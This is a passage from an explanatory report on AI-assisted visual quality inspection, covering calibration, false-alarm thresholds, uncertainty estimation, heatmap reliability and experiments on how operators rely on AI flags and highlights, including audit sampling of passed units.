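Calibration can also worsen when the images change. *RobustDefect-LLM* reports that mild artificial blur, noise and brightness changes reduced the steel classifier's accuracy from 99% to 88%, and stronger ones reduced it to 39%. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested several standard calibration methods on a different task, predicting safety from camera images, and found that they helped less when the images became darker or blurrier. A dirty lens or a failing lamp in a factory could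 have a similar effect, so engineers should repeat the check after any change to the camera or lighting.

### Thresholds without examples of defects

An anomaly detector trained only on good parts does not provide the probabilities that the cost rule needs. Until the factory has collected some defective parts, it can control only the false alarm rate.

Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculates how many good parts an engineer needs to set a threshold that limits false alarms. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among *n* good parts not used in training. The chance that more than 1% of future good parts will score above it is at most 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. With only 150 good parts, the lowest false alarm rate an engineer can guarantee with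 95% confidence is 1.98%. This guarantee holds only while production and imaging stay the same.

A threshold chosen to limit false alarms can still miss many defects. In Deng's tests, one detector scored defective images higher than good ones in 97% of comparisons. But at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10%, it caught an average of only 71% of small point-like defects. That figure ranged from 46% to 88%, depending on which good images Deng used to train the detector and set the threshold. Ranking defective images above good ones is therefore weak evidence that a detector is safe to use at a particular threshold.

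### Estimating uncertainty

A calibrated probability can identify a unit that looks ambiguous, but it is less useful for an unfamiliar unit because it is based on images of faults the factory already knows.

Researchers separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image itself, as when a mark could be either a smudge or a fingerprint. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more training examples can reduce it. A unit with high epistemic uncertainty may show a type of defect that was not in the training data, so an operator should review it even if the model's confidence score is high.

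One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their answers for the same image. If the answers differ, the training examples probably didn't cover images like it. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues trained five such networks for the shaver line. They also built a Bayesian classifier, a single network that slightly and randomly varies some of its learned numerical settings each time it runs. The software runs it repeatedly on the same image and measures how much the answers vary.

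The results are preliminary. The 83% accuracy given earlier for the shaver classifier came from the Bayesian version, after training on 500 images of each of three kinds of fault. The group of five networks correctly classified two fewer of the 24 test images, a difference that could easily be chance. The Bayesian classifier was also poorly calibrated, with an average gap of about 25 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. It took 0.51 seconds per image, compared with 0.06 for the five networks.

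In a simpler test with two kinds of fault, both methods classified all 16 images correctly, and the Bayesian classifier's epistemic uncertainty was zero for every image. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues attribute this to the method and the small test, and do not conclude that the model had nothing left to learn. The main reason to estimate this uncertainty is that it should rise for a new kind of fault. Neither test could check this, because all the test images showed kinds of fault used in training.

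Which items the operator reviews also depends on where the uncertainty check sits in the sequence. On the shaver line, the classifier receives only units that the anomaly detector has flagged. If the detector passes a defective unit, the classifier cannot refer it to a person, however well it estimates its own uncertainty.

Conformal prediction is another way to choose which units the operator reviews. The software gives each unit a set of possible labels, which may contain "good", "defective", both or neither. It uses labelled examples to make the sets large enough to include the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If the set contains exactly one label, the factory acts on that label automatically. Otherwise, it sends the unit to the operator.

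The chosen rate can be misleading when defects are rare, because the software can meet it on the good units alone. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, found this in data on truck air-pressure systems, where 1.7% of records were failures. A standard method with a 90% target included the correct label for only 0.8% of the failures. Applying the target separately to failures and normal records raised this to 89.8%. The improvement required human review, and a version that also took costs into account referred about 34% of cases to technicians. The data were sensor readings, not images, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare defect.

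Even a sensible referral rule may save little work. When Rožanec and colleagues set a 95% confidence threshold for the shaver logos, their methods reduced manual labelling by only 3 to 4% without lowering quality. The saving depends on how many units the model can judge confidently and correctly.

### Screening flags with written rules

Factories whose existing inspection machine raises too many false alarms often cannot change how it calculates its scores. They can instead add a second program that checks each flag and clears those it classifies as false, leaving the rest for the operator. This reduces the operator's work, but any real defect that the second program clears continues down the line without the operator reviewing it.

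The second program can consist of written rules. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* describes such a program at Bosch in India, where two AI models examine 36 photographs taken as each fuel injector needle turns. In a test on 380 needles, rejecting every needle that either model flagged caught all 104 defective ones but also rejected 159 of the 276 good ones (57.6%).

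The engineers then added ten rules based on the factory's existing quality standards. Under these rules, the system ignores marks that are very small or lie outside the needle, applies different size limits to different regions and kinds of mark, and rejects a needle with too many otherwise acceptable marks. With the rules, the system rejected only 30 good needles, or 10.9%, and still caught all 104 defective ones. Most of the improvement came from the limits for particular regions and kinds of mark.

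Catching 104 out of 104 defective needles does not rule out occasional misses. By the same calculation that Deng uses for false alarms, a system that missed nearly 3% of defective needles would still have a 5% chance of catching all 104. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1%, the system would have to catch 299 out of 299.

### Screening flags with a trained model

Where no written standard separates harmless marks from defects, a factory can train a model on operators' past decisions. Pfab and Rothering tested this on circuit boards and found that models that passed an ordinary laboratory test failed on later production. Their public dataset, *Publication data* (Pfab, 2024), covers 132 days on one Siemens production line in Germany. Each record contains the optical machine's measurements of a flagged soldering spot and a label marking it as a real defect or a false alarm.

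They set two targets in advance, which they describe as realistic for a factory. The model had to remove at least 40% of the false alarms and lose at most 1% of the real defects. They define the two measures as

volume reduction = false alarms cleared / all false alarms

slip rate = real defects cleared / all real defects

Both count only items that the optical machine has flagged. Defects that the machine itself missed appear in neither.

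Accuracy, the share of flags judged correctly, is as poor a guide here as it is for whole products. If 9,900 of 10,000 flags are false alarms and 100 are real defects, a program that clears every flag is 99% accurate but lets every defect through. A model that just meets both targets clears 3,960 false alarms and one defect, so it judges 4,059 flags correctly and is only 41% accurate.

In the experiment, a dummy program that called every flag a false alarm reached 99.2% accuracy, higher than most of the trained models. When Pfab and Rothering tuned the models using standard measures, the best one was 99.3% accurate and removed 99.3% of the false alarms, but it also removed 7.8% of the real defects, nearly eight times the limit.

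They then tuned the models for the two targets themselves, using the first half of the data. They trained on a random 80% of it, tested on the other 20%, and repeated each experiment ten times with different random settings. Two models met both targets on average: a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a balanced version that gives the rare defects more weight in training. Results varied between runs, so some individual models would have failed.

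Choosing the threshold was a large part of the difficulty. Another model, XGBoost, could have removed 92% of the false alarms within the 1% limit if the researchers had chosen its threshold after seeing the test results. But a factory has to choose the threshold beforehand, and when the researchers did the same, XGBoost removed 60% of the false alarms and lost 1.5% of the defects.

Pfab and Rothering then simulated using the two successful models in the factory by running them on the second half of the data, divided into five consecutive periods.

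| Data | Balanced forest: false alarms removed | Balanced forest: defects lost | Random forest: false alarms removed | Random forest: defects lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random test split | 80% | 0.8% | 90% | 1.0% |
| Period 1 | 68% | 7.3% | 67% | 10.2% |
| Period 2 | 49% | 5.3% | 52% | 14.6% |
| Period 3 | 65% | 8.6% | 65% | 15.0% |
| Period 4 | 78% | 9.4% | 76% | 10.9% |
| Period 5 | 42% | 9.3% | 40% | 11.0% |

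Both models failed immediately because they missed about 5 to 15% of the real defects in every period, although they still removed roughly the required share of false alarms.

The likely cause is a change in production. When Pfab and Rothering plotted the records, they found clusters that appeared only at certain times. A random split puts records from the same cluster into both the training and the test data, so the test data resembles the training data in a way that future production data may not. Pfab and Rothering recommend checking for such changes first, or at least using the most recent records as the test data.

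The study covers one line and models that work from measurements, so it cannot show how quickly an image-based system would deteriorate elsewhere. It also left the models unchanged in the later periods, when retraining might have helped. Still, it is good evidence that a random test split can badly underestimate how many defects a screen will miss.

Whether such losses make a screen worthless depends on the cost of an escape. Suppose a screen removes 60% of the false alarms and loses 10% of the defects among the 10,000 flags described above. It clears 5,950 flags, which saves 2,975 euros at 0.50 euros per review. The reviewer would have caught nine of the ten lost defects, so the extra escapes cost 1,800 euros at the example line's price of 200 euros each. The screen still saves money overall, and would do so as long as an escape cost less than about 330 euros. For a screen that just met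 both of Pfab and Rothering's targets, that limit would be about 2,200 euros.

A factory may not notice that its screen has deteriorated, because it learns whether a flag was real from the operator's verdict on the flagged board, and the screen is meant to avoid asking for that verdict. Pfab and Rothering suggest still having a person inspect a random sample, which would be a form of audit sample.

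## Judging whether a flagged item is really defective

After a factory decides which units to review, an operator judges whether each one is defective. On the example line, 9.5 of the 59 units flagged each hour are defective. The operator can mistakenly reject a good unit or clear a defective one, and how often each error happens depends partly on what the review screen shows.

### The steps of a review

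For the Siemens experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues modelled their screen on the factory's inspection set-up. The screen shows the worker a photograph of the product, a reference image of a faultless one and the AI's quality score. One version adds a heatmap. The worker presses "approve" or "reject" and can change the answer before submitting it, but cannot return to it afterwards.

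On the example line, a full review might have six steps:

1. The operator compares the unit with the reference image. This can reveal a missing or reversed component that would otherwise look quite normal.
2. The operator reads the AI's score to see whether the unit is a borderline case.
3. The operator looks at the location the AI has marked and decides whether anything is there and, if so, whether it is a defect or something harmless, such as dust.
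4. If the marked location is fine, the operator searches the rest of the surface.
5. The operator passes or rejects the unit. If the photograph is unclear, they take another one or examine the unit itself.
6. The operator enters a reason code, a short standard entry such as "scratch", "dust" or "reflection".

The fourth step is the easiest to skip, because operators can mistake a clean spot under a marking for proof of a false alarm. The AI can correctly flag a unit as defective and still mark the wrong place.

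One useful reason code is "defect outside the marked area", which lets the factory count these cases. The count will be too low because it leaves out every defect that the operator also overlooked. Any labels the factory makes from the codes will omit the same defects.

### How software makes a heatmap

An anomaly detector produces a heatmap almost as a by-product. The detector in the Siemens experiment compares each photograph with images of faultless boards and converts their similarity, measured from 0 to 1, into a quality score from 0 to 100. A score below 90 suggests a defect. The software also rates each pixel by how much it differs from a faultless board. It colours large differences yellow, orange or red and small ones blue, then lays the colours over the photograph, leaving the product partly visible. PatchCore can produce a heatmap in a similar way, because it has already calculated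 a distance for each patch of the image and only has to colour the patches.

A classifier doesn't make this comparison, so engineers need a separate method to find which parts of the image influenced its classification. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested three common methods on classifiers that identify defect patterns on semiconductor wafers.

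The first method, Grad-CAM, uses the network's internal "feature maps". These are coarse grids, each of which records where in the image a certain kind of pattern appears. Grad-CAM calculates how much the network's score for its verdict would change if the values in each map rose slightly, then adds up the maps in proportion:

*w*ₖ = average over all grid positions of ∂*y* / ∂*A*ₖ

heatmap = positive part of Σ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ

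Here *y* is the score for the verdict, *A*ₖ is the *k*th feature map and *w*ₖ is its weight. The software then stretches the result to the size of the photograph. The heatmap can lack much of the photograph's detail because the network shrinks the image first. One of the networks reduces a 64 × 64 pixel wafer image to a 2 × 2 grid before Grad-CAM is applied, so the heatmap can do little more than pick out a quarter of the wafer.

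The second method, attention rollout, works with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly pass information between them. It combines the records of these exchanges to estimate how much each patch contributed to the result. The third, RISE, uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It hides random parts of the image, 4,000 times in these tests, and records the network's confidence each time. Areas that tend to be visible when confidence is high show up as hot on the map.

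None of these maps shows what the fault is. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) studies whether AI-written explanations make such images easier to understand. One of its explanations, for a circuit-board heatmap, says that the map marks where the anomaly is, but not why it occurred or what type of defect it is.

### A correct verdict with the wrong location

Jia and colleagues describe a wafer with a cluster of defects at its centre. The network classified it correctly, but the Grad-CAM heatmap highlighted the lower-left corner. The researchers then covered different parts of the image in turn and found that the network was responding to the centre, so the heatmap was wrong.

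Grad-CAM also failed on another network, where it put a nearly identical blob in the upper-left corner of the example wafer for all nine classes. The correlation between the heatmap and the defects' positions was 0.04 for this network and 0.02 for the first one, so the heatmaps showed almost nothing about where the defects were. Yet both networks had a balanced accuracy of about 90%. Attention rollout on a vision transformer reached a correlation of 0.32, but that network's balanced accuracy was only 80%. A factory that chose its AI by heatmap quality could therefore get less accurate verdicts.

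An anomaly detector can also mislead the operator by highlighting something other than the defect. If a unit has both a speck of dust and a faint crack, the dust may differ more from the good examples and become the brightest spot on the heatmap. The verdict "defective" is correct, and the heatmap accurately marks what raised the score, but the operator sees only the dust.

Researchers often test whether a heatmap is faithful, meaning that it marks the pixels that drove the verdict. In the deletion test, software blanks out pixels, starting with the hottest, and tracks how quickly the network loses confidence. The score is the area under the confidence curve, and lower is better. On the wafers, attention rollout scored 0.21 and Grad-CAM between 0.43 and 0.53, depending on the network. RISE scored about 0.1 for every network, but it needs thousands of model runs per image.

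However, Jia and colleagues found that this ranking depended on the details of the test. When they blurred the hottest pixels instead of blanking them, attention rollout's score rose to 0.69, which is much worse, and Grad-CAM on one network had the best score, 0.56. On photographs of ordinary industrial products, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks where they compared the two.

Tests on the product photographs also showed that a faithful heatmap is not necessarily helpful. The vision transformer's maps did worst on the deletion test but overlapped most with the actual defects. The overlap was still only 24% of the combined area of the marking and the defect, compared with 10 to 14% for the Grad-CAM maps. Low overlap can just mean that the marking is too large, which matters less to an operator than a marking in the wrong place. A more direct test for a review station is to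 run known defective units through the system and count how often the defect lies inside the marked area.

### The Siemens experiment

Senoner and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2021 with the entire available workforce of one shift. Of the 56 participants, six ran out of time and two approved every image, which left 48. These 48 had almost 14 years' experience on average, and each judged the same 200 photographs of circuit boards within 35 minutes. Twenty-eight of the boards (14%) had defects such as missing or wrong components.

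The researchers randomly assigned 22 of these workers to see the AI's score alone and 26 to see the score and a heatmap. Both groups also had the reference image. The two rows above the table's last row follow from the paper's averages.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Detection rate | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
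| Correct AI verdicts overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | – |
| Good boards rejected | 4.8% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Boards misjudged, out of 200 | 13.4 | 2.9 | 5 |
| Seconds per decision | 5.0 | 4.9 | – |

The heatmap raised workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) without slowing them down. With the score alone, they did worse than the AI would have done by itself.

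A calculation from Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, helps to explain the difference. When a person can override an AI, the number of correct decisions changes by

correct overrides − wrong overrides

The Siemens AI was wrong on only five boards, so workers could correct at most five errors but could wrongly overrule 195 correct verdicts. Workers who saw only the AI's score corrected 4.3 errors on average and overruled 12.7 correct verdicts. Those with the heatmap corrected 4.8 and overruled 2.7. Nearly all of the heatmap's benefit therefore came from fewer wrong overrides. The increase in corrected errors is weaker evidence because it rests on the same five boards for every worker.

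The heatmap group's detection rate was also practically the same as the AI's. These workers found nearly all the defects the AI had missed, but they cleared about 7% of the defective boards it had correctly flagged. Workers with the score alone cleared 17 to 19% of those boards. At those rates, the reviewer on the example line would let through about 0.7 defective flagged units an hour with a heatmap and 1.7 without one. The defects the AI misses would bring total escapes to 1.2 an hour with a heatmap and 2.2 without one.

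The experiment had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether either screen was better than no AI help. It also had no placebo, such as a heatmap with random hot spots. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to recognise deceptive texts, and finds that even randomly highlighted words reliably improved their decisions. Some of the gain at Siemens could have come from having any marking, even a random one, perhaps because it made people look more closely.

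The researchers repeated the task with non-experts from an online platform, and the heatmap raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. They also tested 113 radiologists on chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but they overruled fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts with heatmaps (50.8%) than without (57.7%). That comparison also rests on five images. Still, it gives reason to doubt that heatmaps generally help people notice the AI's mistakes, especially when a defect is hard to see even once pointed out.

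### The chocolate-factory experiments

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) deliberately included heatmaps that marked the wrong place, which the Siemens experiment had not done. They ran two laboratory experiments, each with 30 participants, mostly young adults from a university's volunteer pool. Participants looked at photographs of a mould containing 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether one of the bars was faulty. Before each photograph, they read whether an AI had judged the chocolate faulty or okay.

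In half of the AI-assisted trials, a red box also marked the supposed location of any fault the AI reported. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control exactly how often it went wrong. In each experiment, the AI's verdict was correct in 70% of the trials, as was the location of any box. The other 30% were missed faults, false alarms and misplaced highlights in equal numbers. In the misplaced-highlight trials, the AI correctly reported a fault, but the box surrounded a good piece of chocolate elsewhere in the mould.

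In the first experiment, highlights reduced the average response time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds and the error rate from 14.3% to 8.7%. The second used only hairline fractures, the hardest of the six original fault types, on an evenly lit mould. Here highlights reduced the time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds and errors from 24.3% to 12.5%. The averages conceal large differences between the types of trial:

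| Type of trial | Errors without highlights, first experiment | Errors with highlights, first experiment | Errors without highlights, second experiment | Errors with highlights, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault correctly reported and marked | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault correctly reported, wrong place marked | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault missed by the AI | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
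| Good mould correctly passed | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| False alarm | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. With a correct highlight, participants rarely missed faults that they otherwise missed a third of the time. A misplaced highlight made them miss more than half, even though the AI had correctly reported a fault.

Eye tracking showed that this happened because participants searched less. In the second experiment, they spent 1.6 seconds looking at the rest of the mould when the highlight was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no highlight. They looked directly at the fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%. The first experiment showed the same pattern, with smaller differences. This is a failure of search, the first of the two kinds of inspection error described earlier. Few participants skipped the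 search altogether, and most cut it short to varying degrees.

Müller and colleagues point out that the participants' reasoning would look odd in other settings. If an AI labeled a picture "dog" but highlighted the grass, few people would conclude that the picture showed no dog. Müller and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known that an AI can give a correct verdict with a wrong explanation, or may have decided that searching 80 other bars was not worth the effort. Training would help with the first problem but probably not the second.

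With highlights switched on, participants made about as many errors when the AI correctly judged an item defective but highlighted the wrong place as when it missed the fault. In effect, the misplaced highlight cancelled the benefit of the correct verdict.

False alarms did little harm. Participants checked the box, found nothing and moved on. In the second experiment, they were about a second faster than without highlights. But false alarms were unusually easy to dismiss in this task, because any irregularity in the chocolate counted as a fault. On a product with harmless marks, a highlight might lead an operator to mistake one for a defect.

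### How long to keep searching

In the chocolate experiments, a box around good chocolate was equally likely to be a false alarm or a misplaced highlight, so participants who stopped looking after checking the box ignored an even chance of a defect elsewhere on the chocolate. On a real line, the chance of a defect outside the box is much smaller.

Suppose that on the example line, the AI marks the wrong place on one in ten of the defective units it flags. Each hour, the operator sees an average of 0.95 of these units and 49.5 false alarms. A flagged unit with nothing wrong at the marked location then has a 1.9% chance of being defective, almost seven times the 0.28% at which a review became worthwhile at the line's prices. Passing such a unit costs 3.77 euros on average. Another search costing 0.50 euros therefore pays for itself if it finds at least 14% of the remaining defects and rarely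 leads the operator to reject a good unit.

The search finds nothing about 98% of the time, so operators are likely to abandon it. The shortcut from the experiments may therefore be even more tempting in a factory.

A factory need not remove the highlights because of this. At the error rates in both experiments, people would overlook more correctly flagged faults with highlights than without them only if about 60% of the highlights were misplaced. Some of the wafer heatmaps might well be that inaccurate. More accurate highlights would still reduce the number of overlooked faults, but misplaced highlights would account for many of those that remained. In the second experiment, misplaced highlights accounted for 86% of the faults that participants cleared after the AI had correctly reported them.

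### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found that highlights help on average, but their results differ, mainly because the AIs made errors at different rates and of different kinds. The Siemens AI judged 97.5% of boards correctly, while the simulated one gave a correct verdict and location 70% of the time. Siemens workers also had a heatmap for every board, including those the AI had passed. A weak warm spot on a board with a good score may have helped them find defects the AI had missed. In the chocolate experiments, a fault the AI missed never had a highlight.

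The Siemens study is better evidence of what experienced workers do with a good system and familiar products, and the chocolate study of what happens when a highlight is wrong. The chocolate study includes enough wrong highlights to measure their effect, and it compares the same people with and without highlights. Its exact error rates are less likely to apply elsewhere, because the participants were not trained inspectors and had very little time.

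Neither study closely resembles a review station. Two thirds of the chocolate moulds contained a fault, and so did 85% of those the AI reported as faulty. On the example line, only 16% of flagged units are defective. The Siemens boards had a similar share of defects, 14%, but most of the good boards had a good score. A reviewer on the example line sees only flagged units and has to overrule the AI on five out of six. Neither experiment shows how carefully people check a highlight after hundreds of false alarms.

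Other research also supports caution. A review of 68 user studies, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found that heatmaps and similar aids can improve performance but often have no effect or make it worse. Benefits were less common when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI. Most explanation methods have not been tested with users, as the title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) indicates.

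### Judging how serious a fault is

In both studies, each item was either good or defective. Many factory decisions are less clear, such as whether a light scratch is acceptable. Müller and Knoll studied this kind of decision in *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?* (2025). Every chocolate bar in their study had some fault. Participants rated how severe the fault was and decided whether to keep or discard the bar. In half the trials, a heatmap covered the areas that had led an AI to judge the bar faulty.

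The researchers expected heatmaps to make people discard more chocolate, but found no overall effect. With heatmaps, people discarded more when the fault was large and faint but less when it was small and conspicuous, possibly because the colours make a faint fault look more definite and partly hide a conspicuous one. These opposite biases cancelled out in the average, so a factory that checked only its total rejection rate could miss both.

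The biases appeared only when participants relied on the heatmap without looking at the original image. This suggests that operators should judge severity from the original image and use the heatmap only to find the fault. Written limits, such as the size limits Bosch set for different regions of its injector needles, would also give operators a standard to measure the fault against besides the heatmap's colour.

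### Designing the review screen

One way to prevent overreliance is to have operators judge each unit before they see the AI's answer. Their first judgement is then independent, and the factory can measure how the AI changes it. However, Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may cling to their first guess. An operator who has searched a unit and found nothing may then dismiss a correct highlight from the AI.

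This method can only partly work at a review station, because every unit there has been flagged and the operator already knows the AI's verdict. The screen can still hide the score and the marked location until the operator has searched the unit.

The second chocolate experiment gives a rough idea of the possible benefit. When participants knew the AI had reported a fault but saw no highlight, they took about three seconds and missed around 30% of the faults. If they had then seen the highlight and kept anything they had already found, they would have missed at most 29% of the faults with misplaced highlights, instead of 54%, and at most 2% of the others. Operators on the example line would have time for the extra few seconds, because a flagged unit arrives about once a minute. But nobody tested this sequence, and operators who know a highlight is coming may not search very hard before it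 appears.

Delaying the highlight until the operator has searched the product makes most sense where products are small enough to search quickly and misplaced highlights are fairly common. On a crowded circuit board with reliable highlights, that first search would take much longer and keep few defective items from passing.

The form of the highlight also matters. Müller and colleagues describe a radiology experiment by Krupinski and others in which a complete circle around a suspected tumour helped people find tumours inside it more than a broken circle did, but also made them more likely to miss tumours outside it. A thin outline leaves the product visible, while a heatmap can cover the mark that the operator needs to judge. A button that switches the heatmap off helps only if operators use it, so showing the plain photograph beside the marked one is a safer default.

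Another option is to vary the amount of detail with the AI's confidence. *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* (Aharari, 2026) proposes screens for checking trays of frozen seafood and for watching food packages on a conveyor. When confidence is above 90%, the operator sees little more than the verdict. Between 60% and 90%, the screen adds faint markings, and the operator can ask for more. Below 60%, it automatically shows the location, measurements and notes on uncertainty. For high-risk products, it shows these automatically whenever confidence is 90% or lower. The tray screen also has a button for taking a new photograph.

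Aharari has not yet tested the proposal with operators. It should reduce clutter on the screen, but its effect on errors is hard to predict. When the AI's confidence in its verdict is low, it may also locate the defect less accurately, so the screen could show the most markings when they are least reliable. The cut-offs also depend on calibrated confidence scores, which many inspection models lack.

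A factory can compare such designs by giving operators units whose true condition it knows, including some with misplaced highlights. It should count correct and wrong overrides separately, because the override rate alone is not very informative at a station where most flags are false. It should also weight them by cost, since at the example line's prices, one wrongly cleared defect loses as much money as ten correctly dismissed false alarms save.

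## Finding the defects that the AI missed

A better review screen only helps with units that the AI flags. On the example line, the AI passes another 941 units an hour, including about one defective unit every two hours. Under flag review, nobody looks at the passed units, so nobody corrects or records these mistakes.

The factory could pay someone to inspect everything the AI passes. At the prices used earlier, this would cost about 470 euros an hour and save 90 euros in escapes, provided the inspector still caught 90% of the defects. An inspector who expects every unit to be good would probably catch fewer.

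### Why people miss rare defects

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this the low prevalence effect. According to Kunar, the likely causes are that people who seldom find a target stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

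Medical training doesn't prevent people from missing more targets when targets are rare. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (2013) found that when 1% of cases had cancer, clinicians missed cancers that observers found when half the cases had cancer.

The example line has a 1% defect rate before inspection, and *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) notes that rates in mass manufacturing can easily be lower. After the AI removes most of the defects, the rate is about 0.05%. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which used data from millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security, found that players were very bad at detecting the rarest items.

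Most of the industrial evidence agrees, with some exceptions. Embrey (1976), in *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks*, describes a factory study of screw inspection by Fox and Haslegrave. When the screws lay still, the inspectors' detection rate rose linearly with the defect rate. When the screws moved past on a conveyor, the defect rate made no significant difference, perhaps because belt speed mattered more. In *Determining the efficacy of visual inspections at detecting non-biosecurity-compliant goods* (2024), 11 trained inspectors looked for small marks on model mandarins and did equally well at both prevalence levels tested. However, some samples had as many as ten marked fruit in a hundred, so this is weak evidence about defects as rare as one in 1,900.

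The most useful industrial study is Drury and Addison's *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973), which analysed ten months of records from inspectors of glass products. The inspectors caught a smaller share of the faults when the incoming glass was better. Drury and Addison concluded that the group was trying to keep the percentage of defective glass leaving the station constant. After twelve weeks, the inspectors began to get faster feedback on their performance, and the share of faults they missed fell by half. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the factory may have contributed.

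The rarity of defects may affect inspectors' willingness to report them more than their ability to see them. Embrey recounts a dispute over an experiment by Harris, who gave four groups of inspectors different defect rates and found that those with fewer defects caught a smaller share of them. Baker and Schuck reanalysed the data and found no significant difference in sensitivity, which suggests that the inspectors had only become stricter about what they called a defect. This matters for factories because strictness is easier to change than eyesight. In Embrey's own laboratory experiments, people adjusted well to a new defect rate between sessions if they received feedback, and to a change during a session if someone had warned them.

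The evidence on long inspection sessions is mixed. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous inspection. But Schoonard, Gould and Miller (1973), in *Studies of Visual Inspection*, found no change in accuracy during half-day sessions in which nine experienced IBM inspectors examined computer chips. The inspectors still missed 23% of the defective chips, and more than half of those with the two types of fault that were hardest to see. Eighteen per cent of the chips were defective, so these inspectors had many more defects to find than someone checking units that an AI has passed.

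### Treating an unflagged unit as safe

Automation gives people another reason to expect a good unit. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

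Those were commission errors. An operator who overlooks a defect on a unit that the AI passed makes an omission error, which is harder to measure because there is no advice to accept or reject. *MDEF-AI* (2026) proposes the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is safe. It suggests that the problem grows as people trust a system more, but this is a theory unsupported by measurements.

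Kunar's experiments come closer to measuring how well people find what the AI missed. In each of two conditions, students with no medical background searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. A simulated aid drew a red box around 60 of the cancers, put the box in the wrong place for 20 and drew no box for the other 20. In the first experiment, participants missed the most cancers when there was no box, even though Kunar had told them that the aid could leave a cancer unmarked.

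Kunar also tested a sequence much like the search-first review screen considered earlier. In the second experiment, participants missed fewer cancers overall when they searched and answered before seeing the aid's marks than when the marks were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. The second look, with the marks, has to be compulsory, because participants in the first experiment who could choose whether to see the marks did so in only 34% of trials. Kunar also cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people searched less of the image when they knew an aid would follow.

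Some complacency may be a sensible response to a good AI. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) predicts that people spend less time checking as AI errors become rarer, so that a better AI need not reduce the number of errors that get through. A simple version of the argument assumes that each extra second of checking finds the same fraction of the remaining defects. Let *q* be the share of units that are defective when they reach the inspector, *E* the cost of an escape, *w* the cost of a second's checking and *k* the rate at which checking finds defects. After *t* seconds per unit, the average cost is

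cost per unit = *wt* + *Eq* exp(−*kt*)

An inspector who minimises this cost stops when another second would cost as much as it saves, which happens when

share of units that escape = *q* exp(−*kt*) = *w* / (*kE*)

The AI's miss rate affects *q*, but the result does not depend on *q*. If the AI improves, the inspector spends less time checking and just as many defects escape. Further improvements reduce escapes only once *q* is below *w*/(*kE*), where checking is not worth any time. The glass inspectors whom Drury and Addison studied half a century earlier, without any AI, seem to have behaved in much this way.

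On the example line, 0.05% of passed units are defective, far below the 0.28% at which a review becomes worthwhile. Given the factory's costs, operators are therefore largely right to barely glance at passed units. On the kitchen-hood line in *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, operators looked at the component 82% fewer times with the new inspection cell. The danger is that operators will keep looking this rarely after the AI has deteriorated, because they see no sign that it has.

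### Auditing a sample

Operators can use an audit sample to estimate how many defects the AI misses, even if the sample catches few of them. If an operator on the example line inspects a random 10% of the units that the AI passes, that adds 94 units an hour to the 59 flagged units the operator already has. The sample would contain about one missed defect every 20 hours.

At that rate, the factory would need 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks, to collect ten missed defects. Even then, the true rate could be from about half to nearly twice the estimate, with 95% confidence. Finding no missed defects in 60 hours would offer little reassurance, since this would happen one time in 20 even if the AI were missing defects at its usual rate.

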